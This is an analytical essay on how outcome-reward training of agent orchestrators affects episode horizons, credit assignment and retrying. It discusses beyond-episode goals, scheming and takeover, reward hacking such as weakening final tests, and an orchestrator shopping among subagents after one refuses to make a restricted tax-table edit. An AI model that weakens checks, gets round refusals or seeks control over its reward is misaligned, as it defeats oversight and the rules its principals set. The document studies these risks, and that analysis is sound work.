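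The 15 could mean the orchestrator's own steps or the stages it supervises, but the difference is small because the orchestrator usually takes one step per stage. The number isn't fixed, since the developers allowed the orchestrator 100 steps on two of their three tests. A later version of the help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, describes the product as it runs on K3. It still lists the 4,000 steps but no longer mentions the 15.

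An episode can be long even if the orchestrator makes few decisions. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps. If each of the orchestrator's 15 steps started a new group of subagents, and at least one subagent in each group took all 100 steps, the run would have 15 × (1 + 100) = 1,515 critical steps. But only the orchestrator is trained, so training could link at most 15 of its decisions to one another.

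Whether preparation is rewarded can also depend on which measure the trainer limits. If the thirty bugs are independent, the orchestrator can delegate them all at once and finish in two rounds without the tool, one of edits and one of tests. Building the tool takes three rounds if each part depends on the one before, and using it takes a fourth. The tool still saves 27 delegations, but it makes the run two rounds longer, so a tight limit on critical steps would discourage building it. If each bug could be fixed only after the previous one, the run would take 60 rounds without the tool and 33 with it. Kimi's training tasks favor parallel work, so they may reward less long-range preparation than the size of the swarm suggests.

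### How long training episodes are

Kimi's developers limit the number of critical steps in an episode during both training and testing, but they publish the limits only for testing. The training limits may be similar, though the developers don't say so.

Run times for finished products are easier to find than the lengths of training episodes. According to The Decoder, K2.6 can run continuously for over twelve hours on programming work. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that long-running models may act autonomously for hours, days or even weeks. Neither figure gives the length of a training episode. An orchestrator trained in hour-long runs can keep working for days if it saves its plan and reloads it whenever its context fills up, as long as the software keeps calling it.

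### Where an episode really ends

The period over which training rewards a model may differ from the episode that developers define. Carlsmith's 2023 report distinguishes two concepts. An intuitive episode is any natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers call an episode and reward at the end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. If training ran from January 1 to July 1, 2023, the incentivized episode could be far shorter than six months but no longer, because no update could respond to anything that happened after training ended.

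One attempt at the billing repair is an intuitive episode. Whether it is also the incentivized episode depends on how the trainer computes the update.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a game in which each day's agent can either take a reward of 1 or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. Giving the 10 away is like building the surviving testing tool, which hurts the run that builds it and helps later runs. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, simple agents trained with basic policy gradients learned to take the 1, so the day was also their incentivized episode. But agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes learned to give the 10 away. Carlsmith reproduces results for five of these agents, and two of them gave the 10 away almost 90% of the time,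 even though the method ignored rewards from later days.

For example, suppose a selfish choice adds 1 to the same day's reward, and a generous choice adds 10 to the next day's. Suppose also that the agent tends to repeat itself, so that nine out of ten generous days follow another generous day, while only one out of ten selfish days does. Generous days then have an average reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and selfish days have an average of 0.1 × 10 + 1 = 2. A method that compares these averages will favor generosity, even though a selfish choice always gives a higher reward on the day itself.

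The update in the repair job, like Kimi's, avoids this mistake because it compares several attempts at the same task. If an earlier run left a useful tool behind, all eight attempts start with it, so their scores and their average rise together and no attempt gains an advantage. This protection weakens if the attempts run one after another in a shared folder, because some will start with the tool and others without it. Carlsmith calls his understanding of these cases hazy and recommends examining each training process closely and running experiments.

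Developers can also lengthen the incentivized episode by choosing among trained models. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the developers keep whichever does best in the last game. This favors agents that sacrifice earlier games to prepare for the last one. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may be much weaker than the pressure from training updates.

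### Goals that outlast the episode

Even if training rewards nothing after the episode, a model may come to care about what happens afterward. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal "maximize gold coins over all time" and perform just as well, since collecting coins now serves both goals. He compares this with evolution, which never selected people for their effects in a trillion years, but some people care about the very distant future.

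He expects such goals mainly because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve math problems in five minutes may still have the goal of getting a problem solved after the five minutes are up. Similarly, if an orchestrator learns the goal of correct invoices, there is no obvious reason for that goal to end when the final tests run.

However, Carlsmith notes that training never directly rewards concern for consequences after the episode, and punishes it whenever it reduces reward within the episode. If the math model spent its five minutes writing a letter that urged the world to solve the problem within the next century, it would get a low score. Developers can also create such conflicts on purpose by offering the model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, then training against the second option. This works best before the model understands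 that it is in training. Afterwards, a model that wants coins over all time might take the coins now to avoid being changed.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could create a long-term goal because the goal improves the score. Suppose a model is curious only about things within the episode, and this curiosity distracts it from its task. If its curiosity extended further into the future, the model might perform well now so that it could satisfy its curiosity later. But training changes a model in tiny steps that each have to help, and extending the curiosity slightly may not help. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to someone's brain could turn a person who mostly wants to spend time with family into one devoted to the distant future. He doesn't rule out a similar change in AI, because small changes can sometimes have surprising effects in systems with so many parameters.

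Carlsmith distinguishes calendar time from "model time", which is measured in units such as tokens or clicks. A model might learn that it has a hundred clicks to finish a task without connecting that limit to any number of hours. He thinks this makes goals that extend past the episode somewhat more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within a particular stretch of calendar time.

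Delegation makes the mismatch larger. An orchestrator that has learned to finish in 15 steps may have worked only with subagents that reply within minutes. If it later hands work to subagents that each take a week, the same 15 steps could last months.

### Why longer episodes might still matter

In a month-long episode, training punishes a model for ignoring consequences up to a month away, which is still far short of a trillion years. Carlsmith points out that the argument against expecting beyond-episode goals, that training doesn't directly reward them, applies equally to month-long and five-minute episodes.

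Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. To become a schemer, a model may need habits of attention, beliefs about the future and practice in thinking several moves ahead, as well as a new goal. Learning to do well in longer episodes gives it more of these, so less would have to change for it to start caring about what comes later. Carlsmith also suggests, more speculatively, that long episodes could lead a model to think more about things beyond the episode, and that it could then form goals about them.

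He also has an intuition, which he says he can't justify, that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. Appealing to simplicity doesn't help much, because "five minutes" doesn't seem meaningfully simpler than "a month".

These reasons are plausible, but Carlsmith offers no measurements. The effect of practice in planning is the easiest to check, since evaluators could train orchestrators on short and long jobs and compare how far ahead they prepare. It is harder to detect whether the orchestrators care about the results.

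Short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals. Suppose a company wants an AI that raises its profits over the next year. Waiting a year for each reward would be too slow, so developers might reward short-term behavior that they expect to lead to long-term profit. The model could then learn to care about long-term profit itself, even though no reward depended on the actual profit, or it could learn to please the people who judge its behavior. If the judges predicted the profit perfectly, the training update would be the same as if the trainer had waited for the actual result.

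MONA's overseers also reward expected usefulness, but only for the rest of the task. An overseer who looked years ahead would steer the model toward planning years ahead too. Carlsmith adds that such judgments are less precise than real results. An overseer may expect a strategy to make the company successful in three years without noticing that it will also harm other people, which makes it harder to tell which long-term goal the model is learning.

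### A week or a month

Rohin Shah, head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks the likely length of training episodes is a reason not to expect ambitious goals by default. In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he accepted that inaccurate feedback could fairly easily teach AIs to deceive people by accident. But he said developers weren't going to run reinforcement learning over year-long attempts and would perhaps go to "a week or a month at most". He would expect a model trained this way to learn to exploit any opportunity for a high score at the end of the week. He argued that world takeover is a sensible means only for goals with a significantly longer horizon.

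Shah was speaking for himself, not for Google, and was guessing about the future, so he wasn't disclosing how long any company's training episodes are. Commenters have quoted a condensed version that makes his guess sound like a report of current practice, with a limit of one week.

Shah's prediction follows well from how the update works. An outcome reward at the end of a week doesn't directly reward an orchestrator for actions whose benefits come a year later. But a week allows a lot of preparation. If K2.6's 4,000 tool calls and twelve hours of running time described the same run, a week at that pace would contain about 56,000 calls. That is enough to build many testing tools, acquire extra computing power or get access to other systems, if any of these raised the final score. Carlsmith notes that over a month, preparation could include helping to seize control of the reward process. Shah's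 argument is therefore much more reassuring about permanent takeover than about reward hacking, which he expects.

The argument also depends on what the model learns from those weeks. Shah considers it plausible, though not the default expectation, that deception learned on short tasks could generalize to long ones, and he says he knows of no argument that rules this out.

*Non-myopia stories* lists six ways in which a system trained on short horizons could come to care about longer ones, including imitation of people who care about the future, a bias towards simpler goals that have no time limit, and training objectives that depend on estimates of future consequences. The list does not show how likely any of them is. For orchestrators, imitation is probably the most plausible, because they begin as models of human text, and people in that text often plan years ahead.

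### Byrnes on plans longer than training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on what he calls brain-like AI, rejects the assumption that how far ahead an agent plans depends on the length of its training. A critic had argued, much as Shah does, that an AI would seek power only if doing so brought benefits within the period over which training counts consequences, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that people can imagine a plan that takes days or decades, judge whether its results seem good, and decide on that basis whether to pursue it, and he gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

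On this view, an agent can learn from short-term rewards which kinds of outcome are good, then apply that judgment to outcomes however far in the future. An orchestrator that learned to value working invoices by doing many one-hour jobs might judge a five-year plan by whether it leads to working invoices. Episode length would limit the experiences from which the model learned its values, but not how far ahead it applied them.

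A child's career plan is weaker evidence about orchestrators than it first appears. The child hears adults talk about careers, sees them admire long-term plans, and may not stick to the plan for thirty years. The example does show that a mind can form a plan much longer than any it has carried out. Language models can also write a ten-year plan on request, but that is different from pursuing one unprompted.

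Byrnes was also mainly discussing brain-like AI, which doesn't exist yet. In his reply about planning range, he set aside the training of language models on tasks with checkable answers, saying his claims about it were less strong. The billing repair is such a task, since final tests check the result. He does think his wider case for scheming would apply to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from learning to predict text. Current orchestrators don't clearly meet that condition.

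Byrnes had also warned that a training setup designed to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones. The critic agreed, but said that this supported a claim that scheming might happen, not that it was bound to. Byrnes accepted this and said that was why he had called the concern secondary. They still disagree about whether an agent that learns to value results within its training period will also value similar results later on, which the length of the period doesn't settle.

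### What the length of an episode can settle

If developers published how long their training episodes were, outsiders could work out which preparations could have earned reward. For the testing tool, they would check whether any training job had more than three bugs left when the orchestrator could build it, whether delegations were scarce, and whether files survived between attempts. An episode with only two bugs could not have taught tool-building through its savings, but the orchestrator might have picked up the habit from human programmers, who often build tools.

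Episode length is less informative about an orchestrator that had the chance to learn. Two orchestrators trained on the same thirty-bug jobs could both build the tool every time. On a job with two bugs left, one might still build it out of habit, while the other skips it because it no longer helps. If a third orchestrator knows that the tool will help tomorrow's run and builds it today even though this lowers its own score, that would be evidence of a beyond-episode goal, subject to the same checks as the copied server password.

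## What a single reward at the end can teach

Even when an episode is long enough for the testing tool to be worth building, the orchestrator may never learn to build it. Training has to link the tool to better results, and the only signal is one score at the end of each run. The third premise of the argument for goal pursuit is that this signal is strong enough to teach instrumental steps.

### One score for every action

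Under uniform credit, the trainer gives every action in a run the same weight, as it did with the duplicate search in the repair job. This can also penalize good decisions. If an orchestrator builds the testing tool but a subagent then garbles the last edit and causes the run to fail, the update makes building the tool less likely.

Every step can get the same credit even when the reward depends on the individual steps. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) describes a reward equal to the final answer's score times the share of tool calls that reduced the model's uncertainty. If the answer scores 0.8 and three of four calls reduced uncertainty, the reward is 0.6. The trainer compares that reward with those of other attempts and applies the result to every token, so the call that didn't reduce uncertainty gets as much credit as the three that did. In a second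 version, the trainer scores each tool call separately.

Comparing many attempts still separates useful actions from useless ones. What matters is how many runs that takes.

### Diffuse credit and untried alternatives

Zhang makes two informal observations about this in the May 2026 survey. The first is credit diffusion. When a whole run shares one final reward and every decision gets equal credit, the effect of any single decision becomes harder to distinguish as the run gets longer. Subtracting the average score leaves only the variation between runs, and many decisions contribute to that variation. The second is that decisions contribute very unequally. One message explaining why a plan will fail can rescue a run of 1,500 steps, but uniform credit gives it the same weight as a routine message.

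Second, if the orchestrator always starts a search subagent at a certain point in the billing repair, its successes don't show whether it could have succeeded without one. Comparing runs that include a search with runs that don't isn't enough, because the orchestrator may skip the search only when the bug is easy. A fair comparison requires trying both choices from the same point in the same run.

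Zhang proves neither observation and gives no rate for the first. Zhang also acknowledges exceptions to the second, such as when the data cover both choices. An orchestrator that picks its actions partly at random will sometimes skip the search, and all attempts at a task start from the same situation, so the data can cover both choices for the first decision. After that, the attempts' histories diverge, and two attempts rarely reach the same point and then choose differently.

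A policy-gradient update can train the orchestrator without estimating the value of each delegation. The update points in the right direction on average as long as the orchestrator sometimes tries both options, but the orchestrator learns almost nothing about an option it almost never tries.

### How many runs it takes

A simple calculation shows how strongly the size of an effect matters. It is an illustration, not a measurement of any real system. Suppose an orchestrator succeeds about half the time, and someone wants to know whether one choice works better than another. A common threshold is a gap of two standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the variation due to chance. If $d$ is the true difference in success rates and $n$ is the number of runs with each choice, the gap reaches the threshold when

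$$d = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2}{d^2}$$

| Difference in success rate | Runs needed with each choice |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 5,000 |
| 20 points | 50 |
| 50 points | 8 |

A difference 25 times smaller takes 625 times as many runs to detect.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly credit diffuses in a simplified case. Suppose success depends on $k$ independent choices, each between two options that the orchestrator picks equally often. Because the score can only be 0 or 1, the squares of the differences these choices make to the success rate can add up to at most 1. If all the choices matter equally, each makes a difference of at most $1/\sqrt{k}$, and detecting it takes at least $2k$ runs with each option. With 15 choices, the difference is at most 26 percentage points and takes at least 30 runs to detect. With 1,500 choices, it is at most 2.6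 points and takes at least 3,000 runs. Real choices are neither independent nor equally important, but this supports Zhang's first observation when many decisions each matter a little.

However, training can make progress before an effect reaches two standard errors, because each batch moves the weights slightly in a direction that is right on average, and these small movements add up across tasks. Also, 5,000 runs is a small number compared with the tens of millions of sandboxes that Moonshot created for Kimi K3.

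A single reward at the end teaches a choice more easily when the choice comes up often in a similar form. Running the tests before stopping is relevant to almost every programming job, so training could teach it even if it helped by only two points. A scheme that works only in one unusual kind of project might never come up often enough to be learned. A general disposition to prepare for later work would come up often enough, provided the model treats preparation in different projects as the same kind of choice. A noisy reward therefore makes particular long-range plans harder to learn than a general habit of planning.

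### Large effects come first

How fast training reinforces a choice depends on both how often the orchestrator makes it and how much it helps. In a simplified orchestrator, a single adjustable number sets the odds between two options. If the orchestrator picks one option with probability $p$, and that option's success rate is higher by $d$, the average push towards that option is $p(1-p)\,d$.

| Choice | How often the orchestrator makes it | Gain in success | Average push |
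|---|---|---|---|
| Careful preparation | 50% | 2 points | 0.005 |
| Shortcut | 0.1% | 50 points | 0.0005 |
| Shortcut | 1% | 50 points | 0.005 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 50 points | 0.045 |

At first, training reinforces the rare shortcut ten times more slowly than the preparation. But each gain makes the shortcut more common, which speeds up the next gain. By the time the shortcut appears in 10% of runs, training reinforces it nine times faster. So once the orchestrator has tried a shortcut more than a few times, training will probably teach it well before any subtle plan. If the orchestrator never tries the shortcut, training doesn't reinforce it.

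A successful shortcut also makes other skills harder to learn. If weakening the final tests always produces a pass, careful editing no longer changes the score in those runs, so training stops rewarding it.

### What final scores have taught search agents

Search agents are the best place to look for these effects, because developers often train them only on whether the final answer is correct. This training works for short tasks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes an agent that alternated between reasoning and search queries and was rewarded for matching the correct answer exactly. With four attempts per question, its score on questions it hadn't trained on rose from 25.1% to 41.7%.

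It is less clear whether more detailed rewards would work better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a recent group of methods that treat the single final score as too sparse and also reward individual searches, for example for the information they add. But the paper finds that none of the standard recipes it discusses varied the form of the final reward in a controlled way, and the closest attempt was a side experiment with one random seed.

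One known failure of a final reward is too little effort. *OpenReward* (2025) trains models to judge long answers, using tools to check the facts. It reports that rewarding only the final judgment led to "lazy searching", while rewarding tool calls regardless of the result led to too many searches. The adopted method rewards tool calls only if the final judgment is correct. Lazy searching is to be expected because the final reward is a weak signal. A judge can often be right without looking anything up, so an extra search makes only a small difference to its score.

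A final score can also teach the wrong skill. In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search for documents and use them to answer a question. The researchers wanted good searchers, because in a real product a different model would often write the answer. Early in training, the agents got better at both searching and answering. Later, their reward rose mainly because they made better use of the documents they found. When the researchers gave several versions of the agent the same document, the one trained only on its own final answers used it best.

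This specialization made the agents less useful as components. Search-R1, an earlier agent that the researchers retrained for comparison, averaged 28.9% accuracy across five question-answering tests. Accuracy fell to 24.6% when a frozen model with 3 billion parameters answered from the documents Search-R1 found. Jiang and colleagues then trained their own agent in a second stage, with a reward based mainly on whether a frozen model could answer from its documents. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 29.2% with the same 3-billion-parameter model writing the answers.

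Getting better at using information can reportedly become a form of reward hacking. This is a mild case, since the agent gave correct answers, as the reward required. But it shows a limit of uniform credit. One score for searching and answering together can't show which of the two improved, so training favors whichever is easier to improve. An orchestrator could similarly learn to write convincing final reports from poor subagent work instead of learning to delegate well.

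Jiang and colleagues also tried more detailed rewards, which penalized repeated passages and adjusted for overlap to make the agent find more varied documents. Every version led to what they call severe reward hacking, and they warn that the agent may simply add irrelevant passages. This result agrees with the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), which argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because every extra term gives the model something new to exploit.

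This is compatible with the argument that rewarding only the final state leaves agents free to find shortcuts, because the two claims are about different kinds of hack. In the billing repair, a single final score gives the orchestrator no reward for ordering pointless searches, but it also does nothing to discourage weakening the tests. Adding rewards for intermediate steps creates new things to fake, and it helps protect the tests only if one of those rewards makes weakening them less worthwhile.

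A shortcut can also stop further learning. *SAGE* (2025) trained agents to rewrite queries so that a search engine would return better results. The agents fell back on copying the original query, which kept them from finding better rewrites, so the developers added a penalty for copying. Copying is safe and an agent's early rewrites are probably unreliable, so copying earns a higher score until the agent has had enough practice at rewriting. The same could happen with delegation, which is why Kimi's developers added temporary bonuses for it.

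Search agents choose which sources to consult, so they can also affect the evidence behind their own reward. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the resulting failures "tool-call hacking" and describes them as subtle and common among search agents trained with reinforcement learning.

These cases show what final scores can do in runs with a few searches, but none of them compares a final score with other rewards on long delegation chains. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling model on tasks with several tool-using steps to study how hacking relates to reinforcement learning. This comparison can show whether reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking, but it can't isolate the effect of having only one score at the end.

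### Comparing decisions from the same point

E³-Orch tackles the problem of untried alternatives directly. Liu and colleagues point out that two complete runs can end differently because of what happened before a decision, what the orchestrator chose afterwards, or luck in the subagents' work. Their training therefore branches:

1. The orchestrator makes several complete attempts at a task.
2. The training program picks some of the milestones and plans in each attempt and returns to the point just before them.
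3. The orchestrator decides again from that point, and everything after the new decision runs afresh. If the program picked a milestone, the orchestrator chooses a new milestone and a new plan. If it picked a plan, the milestone stays the same.
4. The program repeats this for several rounds, then scores each decision by the results of all the runs that continue from it.

In the repair job, the program could return to the point just after the search report and have the orchestrator write a different editing request. Both requests would follow the same report, so the quality of the search could not explain a difference in their results. Luck in the later steps would still matter, but running several continuations of each request would reduce its effect. For the first decision in a run, only the extra continuations help, because all attempts already start from the same point.

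Liu and colleagues tested what happens without branching by training the orchestrator on ordinary independent runs instead.

| Type of task | Score with branching | Score with ordinary runs | Tokens with branching | Tokens with ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3 | 48.8 | 6,200 | 7,800 |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks | 66.5 | 62.3 | 3,300 | 4,400 |
| Research questions | 14.2 | 10.0 | 10,400 | 11,800 |

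The token figures are average output per task, weighted by cost. Of the five changes in the main comparison, switching to ordinary runs lowered scores the most on all three types of task. This is good evidence that comparing alternatives from a shared history helps an orchestrator learn. But the experiment used a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator, and the rewards also covered cost and whether plans were well formed.

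### Learned critics and Puppeteer

A learned critic, a model that predicts the final score from the situation so far, can also make credit more precise. If the critic estimates that the billing repair has a 40% chance of success before a search and 60% after the report, the trainer can credit the search with 0.2, whatever happens later.

Zhang names Puppeteer as an orchestrator trained with a critic. However, *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Puppeteer, gives a simpler rule that multiplies the gradient of every choice in a run by the run's total reward, so credit is uniform. The total includes a penalty for each step, so the reward depends on more than success. The orchestrator can end a run by choosing an agent whose role is to terminate it, so the penalty gives it a reason to stop early. Zhang's finding that no method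 explicitly trains the stopping decision may therefore be too strong.

Puppeteer's episodes lasted four steps, so its results are evidence about uniform credit in very short runs. When all the agents used the same 8-billion-parameter model, training raised the average score on four tests from 0.507 to 0.615. With a mixture of small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores on two of the four tests fell. Four steps should be an easy case for uniform credit, so the small gain suggests that short runs alone don't guarantee much learning. However, the mixture started from a higher score, which left it less room to improve.

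### Faster learning or a stronger push

Branching and critics don't necessarily make training count consequences further into the future. E³-Orch scores a milestone by whether the runs that follow it end in a correct answer. An accurate critic makes updates less noisy without changing their average. In theory, more precise credit assignment speeds up learning but doesn't change what training rewards.

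The distinction is smaller in practice because developers have limited computing time. If branching cut the number of runs needed by a factor of ten, a plan worth two points would take about 500 runs with each choice instead of 5,000. Training that was too noisy to teach the plan could then teach it within the same budget. More precise credit assignment would make the learned behavior follow the reward more closely, including its long-range parts.

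More precise credit would also make shortcuts easier to learn, so it doesn't help when the reward favors the wrong outcome. A critic trained on past results would give credit for weakening the tests once it had learned that this leads to a pass. MONA's overseers, by contrast, judge a step without using its results.

Liu and colleagues' results don't show whether their orchestrator planned further ahead. By the end of training it used about 27 steps per task, against 36 for an orchestrator trained with the standard method. Better planning could explain this, but so could the reward for low cost. The orchestrator also got better at matching subagents to tasks. The share of its calls sent to the cheaper model rose from 59% to 75% in mathematics and fell from 55% to 32% in a simulated household. But choosing a suitable subagent mostly helps within the same subtask, so this improvement is little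 evidence that the orchestrator learned to prepare for later ones.

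## Why outcome reward favours trying again

An orchestrator can raise its final score without preparing for later steps. When a subtask fails, it can retry by repeating the delegation call, rewording it, choosing another subagent or changing the method. Outcome training makes retrying more likely to the extent that it leads to more successes.

### Attempts that cost nothing

Suppose the hardest edit in the billing repair has a 20% chance of working on each attempt, whatever happened on the attempts before. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

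$$1 - 0.8^{n}$$

which is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. If eventual success earns 1 and attempts cost nothing, one more attempt always raises the expected reward, so the best policy is never to stop.

Training could teach an orchestrator to retry faster than it could teach almost any kind of preparation. Five attempts succeed 47 percentage points more often than one. By the rough rule $n = 2/d^2$, where $d$ is the difference in success rate, detecting that gain takes about nine runs with each choice, while detecting a two-point gain from a plan takes 5,000. Subtasks also fail in many different jobs, so the orchestrator gets plenty of practice at retrying.

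Real attempts are not independent, because a frozen subagent that misread a request once may misread it again. If each identical request had only a 5% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 23% of the time, and training would favor retries that change something. But an orchestrator that always reworded the request after one failure and switched subagents after two might score as well as one that assessed each failure, so persistence alone is weak evidence for the fourth premise.

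### When the task may be impossible

Now suppose the edit is only 50% likely to be possible, and a possible edit still works on 20% of attempts. Each failure makes it less likely that the edit is possible. After $n$ failures, Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, gives

$$P(\text{possible}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^{n}}{0.5 \times 0.8^{n} + 0.5}$$

and the next attempt works with a fifth of that probability. Let each attempt cost 0.05, on the same scale as the reward of 1 for success.

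| Failures so far | Chance that the edit is possible | Chance that the next attempt works | Average gain after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% | +0.050 |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% | +0.039 |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% | +0.018 |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% | +0.008 |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% | −0.001 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | −0.031 |

Stopping is best after five failures, because the next attempt isn't worth the penalty and later attempts are even less likely to succeed. With a penalty of 0.01 per attempt, stopping is best after 14 failures. With no penalty, stopping is never best, because the chance of success never falls to zero.

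The orchestrator's doubt about whether the edit is possible matters as much as the penalty for each attempt. If it knew the edit was possible, each attempt would gain 0.15 on average after the penalty, and it should keep trying until it succeeded.

Stopping also loses some successes, because after five failures there is still a one-in-four chance that the edit is possible. An orchestrator that stops there succeeds on 34% of such tasks, while one that makes up to twenty attempts succeeds on 49%. A developer who looked only at success rates would prefer the second, although its average reward after costs is −0.13, compared with +0.13 for the first.

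Real agents face the same trade-off. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training on success alone would penalise the lost successes without rewarding the savings, so it would discourage agents from stopping when they predict failure.

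### Refused and blocked subtasks

Suppose a subagent declines to change a tax table because company rules reserve it for the accounting staff. In the final score, this looks like any other failed attempt. The orchestrator can report the refusal and stop, which earns 0, or it can look for another subagent that will make the change. If each new subagent has a 30% chance of doing so and each call costs 0.05, the value $V$ of asking until one agrees is

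$$V = 0.3 + 0.7\,V - 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad V \approx 0.83$$

Respecting the refusal would therefore have to earn more than 0.83, almost as much as finishing the job, before it became the best choice.

Penalties are the alternative, but they depend on the training program detecting forbidden changes. If it detected half of them and scored those 0, each further call to a subagent would still gain 0.10 on average. A penalty of 1 for each detected change would turn that gain into a loss of 0.05, so stopping would be best.

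Rewarding every report of failure encourages an orchestrator to give up too early. In the earlier example with the doubtful edit, a reward of 0.3 for any such report would make it best to stop after three failures instead of five, and a reward above 0.5 would make it best not to try at all. A trainer who wants to reward only justified stopping has to know which subtasks are impossible or forbidden. Even then, without a penalty for each attempt, an orchestrator loses nothing by using up its attempts on an impossible subtask before it reports failure.

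Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) created the failures in *Bench2Robust* themselves, so they knew which ones an agent could overcome. In some training episodes a retry could work, in others the agent had to switch tools, and in the rest the task was impossible. They still gave no reward for correctly giving up, because they feared that agents would learn to stop too early. Instead they relied on written guidance and practice with impossible tasks. The reward fell as episodes grew longer, but a completed task without repeated calls still earned at least 0.3 and a failed one at most 0.3, so finishing late was never worse than stopping. Making the same call four times reduced the reward to zero, which discouraged exact repetition but not rewording.

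Agents already tend to continue after they have seen enough to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on software repairs that had been deliberately made impossible to finish without outside help, for example by making the source code read-only. In 98.6% of these runs the agent collected enough evidence of the obstacle, usually within about the first ten steps. It then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the limit of 80 steps. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, that share fell to 6.7%. The share of runs in which the agent made unsafe requests after collecting the evidence, such as asking to disable tests, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. A small drawback was that in ten runs the agent handed over temporary faults that would have cleared on a retry.

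The evidence on refusals is more mixed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports how agents responded when a search tool refused to return results for unanswerable questions. Search-R1, which was never rewarded for answering "unknown", declined to answer less than 1% of the time. Three other models declined 84% of the time, up from 24% when the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. This fits the idea that agents don't learn to stop if they aren't rewarded for stopping. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also declined only 3.2% of the time, so the missing reward may not fully explain the result.

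Even a reward that consistently favors respecting refusals may leave some violations. In a formal model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), an agent that never earns reward for a forbidden task attempts it with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

after $n$ experiences, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe its initial leaning towards and against the task. If both are 1, the probability is 10% after 8 experiences and 1% after 98, but it never reaches zero. A built-in prohibition does prevent every violation, but it can't be corrected by experience if the rule turns out to be wrong. In an orchestrator, the equivalent would be software that makes the tax table unavailable to every subagent.

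### Training the decision to stop

Zhang found no explicit training of the stopping decision in 84 works as of May 2026. Runs in these works ended when an outside signal, such as a program that checks answers, indicated success, or when they reached a fixed number of steps. Zhang proposed adding a stop action and training it on reward minus cost, so that the orchestrator compares the expected gain from one more step with its cost. The last column of the table above shows this comparison.

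Puppeteer's penalty for each step comes close to training the decision whether to stop or try again. Dang and colleagues increased the penalty with each step, so the incentive to stop grows as a run goes on.

Later methods do train the decision to continue or stop. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, November 2026), the orchestrator chooses at each point between calling an agent and stopping, and its reward is the accuracy of the result minus a penalty for tokens. A call that uses 3,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.007 under the lower of two penalties and by 0.09 under the higher. The orchestrator trained with the higher penalty used 1,000 to 5,600 tokens per task, compared with 5,100 to 11,500 for the lower one. Some of that difference may come from choosing agents that use fewer tokens rather than stopping earlier. The orchestrator also made at most five decisions per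 task, so the experiment provides little evidence about stopping in long runs.

Liu and Xiong also found that the way training assigns credit can favor another try over a better method. On programming tasks, a version that credited each decision separately used its calls to bring in a second programmer. It never learned to use an agent that tests and repairs the first program, because that agent helps only once there is a program to repair. Its accuracy was 17 points lower on one set of programming tasks and 7 points lower on another.

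*PFedMA* (2026) describes another orchestrator with a termination action, which is penalized for the agents it calls in each round. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the decision to a separate controller, trained after the orchestrator to predict whether more agent calls are worthwhile. For a single model's reasoning, *OS-Pruner* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to continue only when the expected improvement outweighs the extra tokens used. These methods teach a system to stop when more work isn't worthwhile. In Liu and Xiong's system, stopping means submitting whatever the agents have produced, and the reward includes nothing for recognizing that a task can't or shouldn't be done.

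Most orchestrators have some limit on effort, but the form of the limit changes the incentive.

| Rule | Effect on retrying |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of steps | Caps the attempts, but using all of them is still best |
| A limit on critical steps | Leaves simultaneous attempts almost free |
| A cost for every attempt | Makes stopping best once the chance of success falls below the cost |
| A cost only when the answer is right | Favors cheap successes, but gives no reason to give up |
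| A penalty for identical calls | Favors rewording or switching |

When an orchestrator has a step limit and several separately rewarded subtasks, it has a reason to move on from a stuck subtask, because each further attempt leaves fewer steps for the others. This reason disappears if the reward requires every subtask to succeed, as the final tests in the billing repair do.

If an orchestrator runs ten subagents at once on the same edit, and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. This takes about as long as a single attempt, so Kimi's limit on critical steps does little to discourage this kind of retrying.

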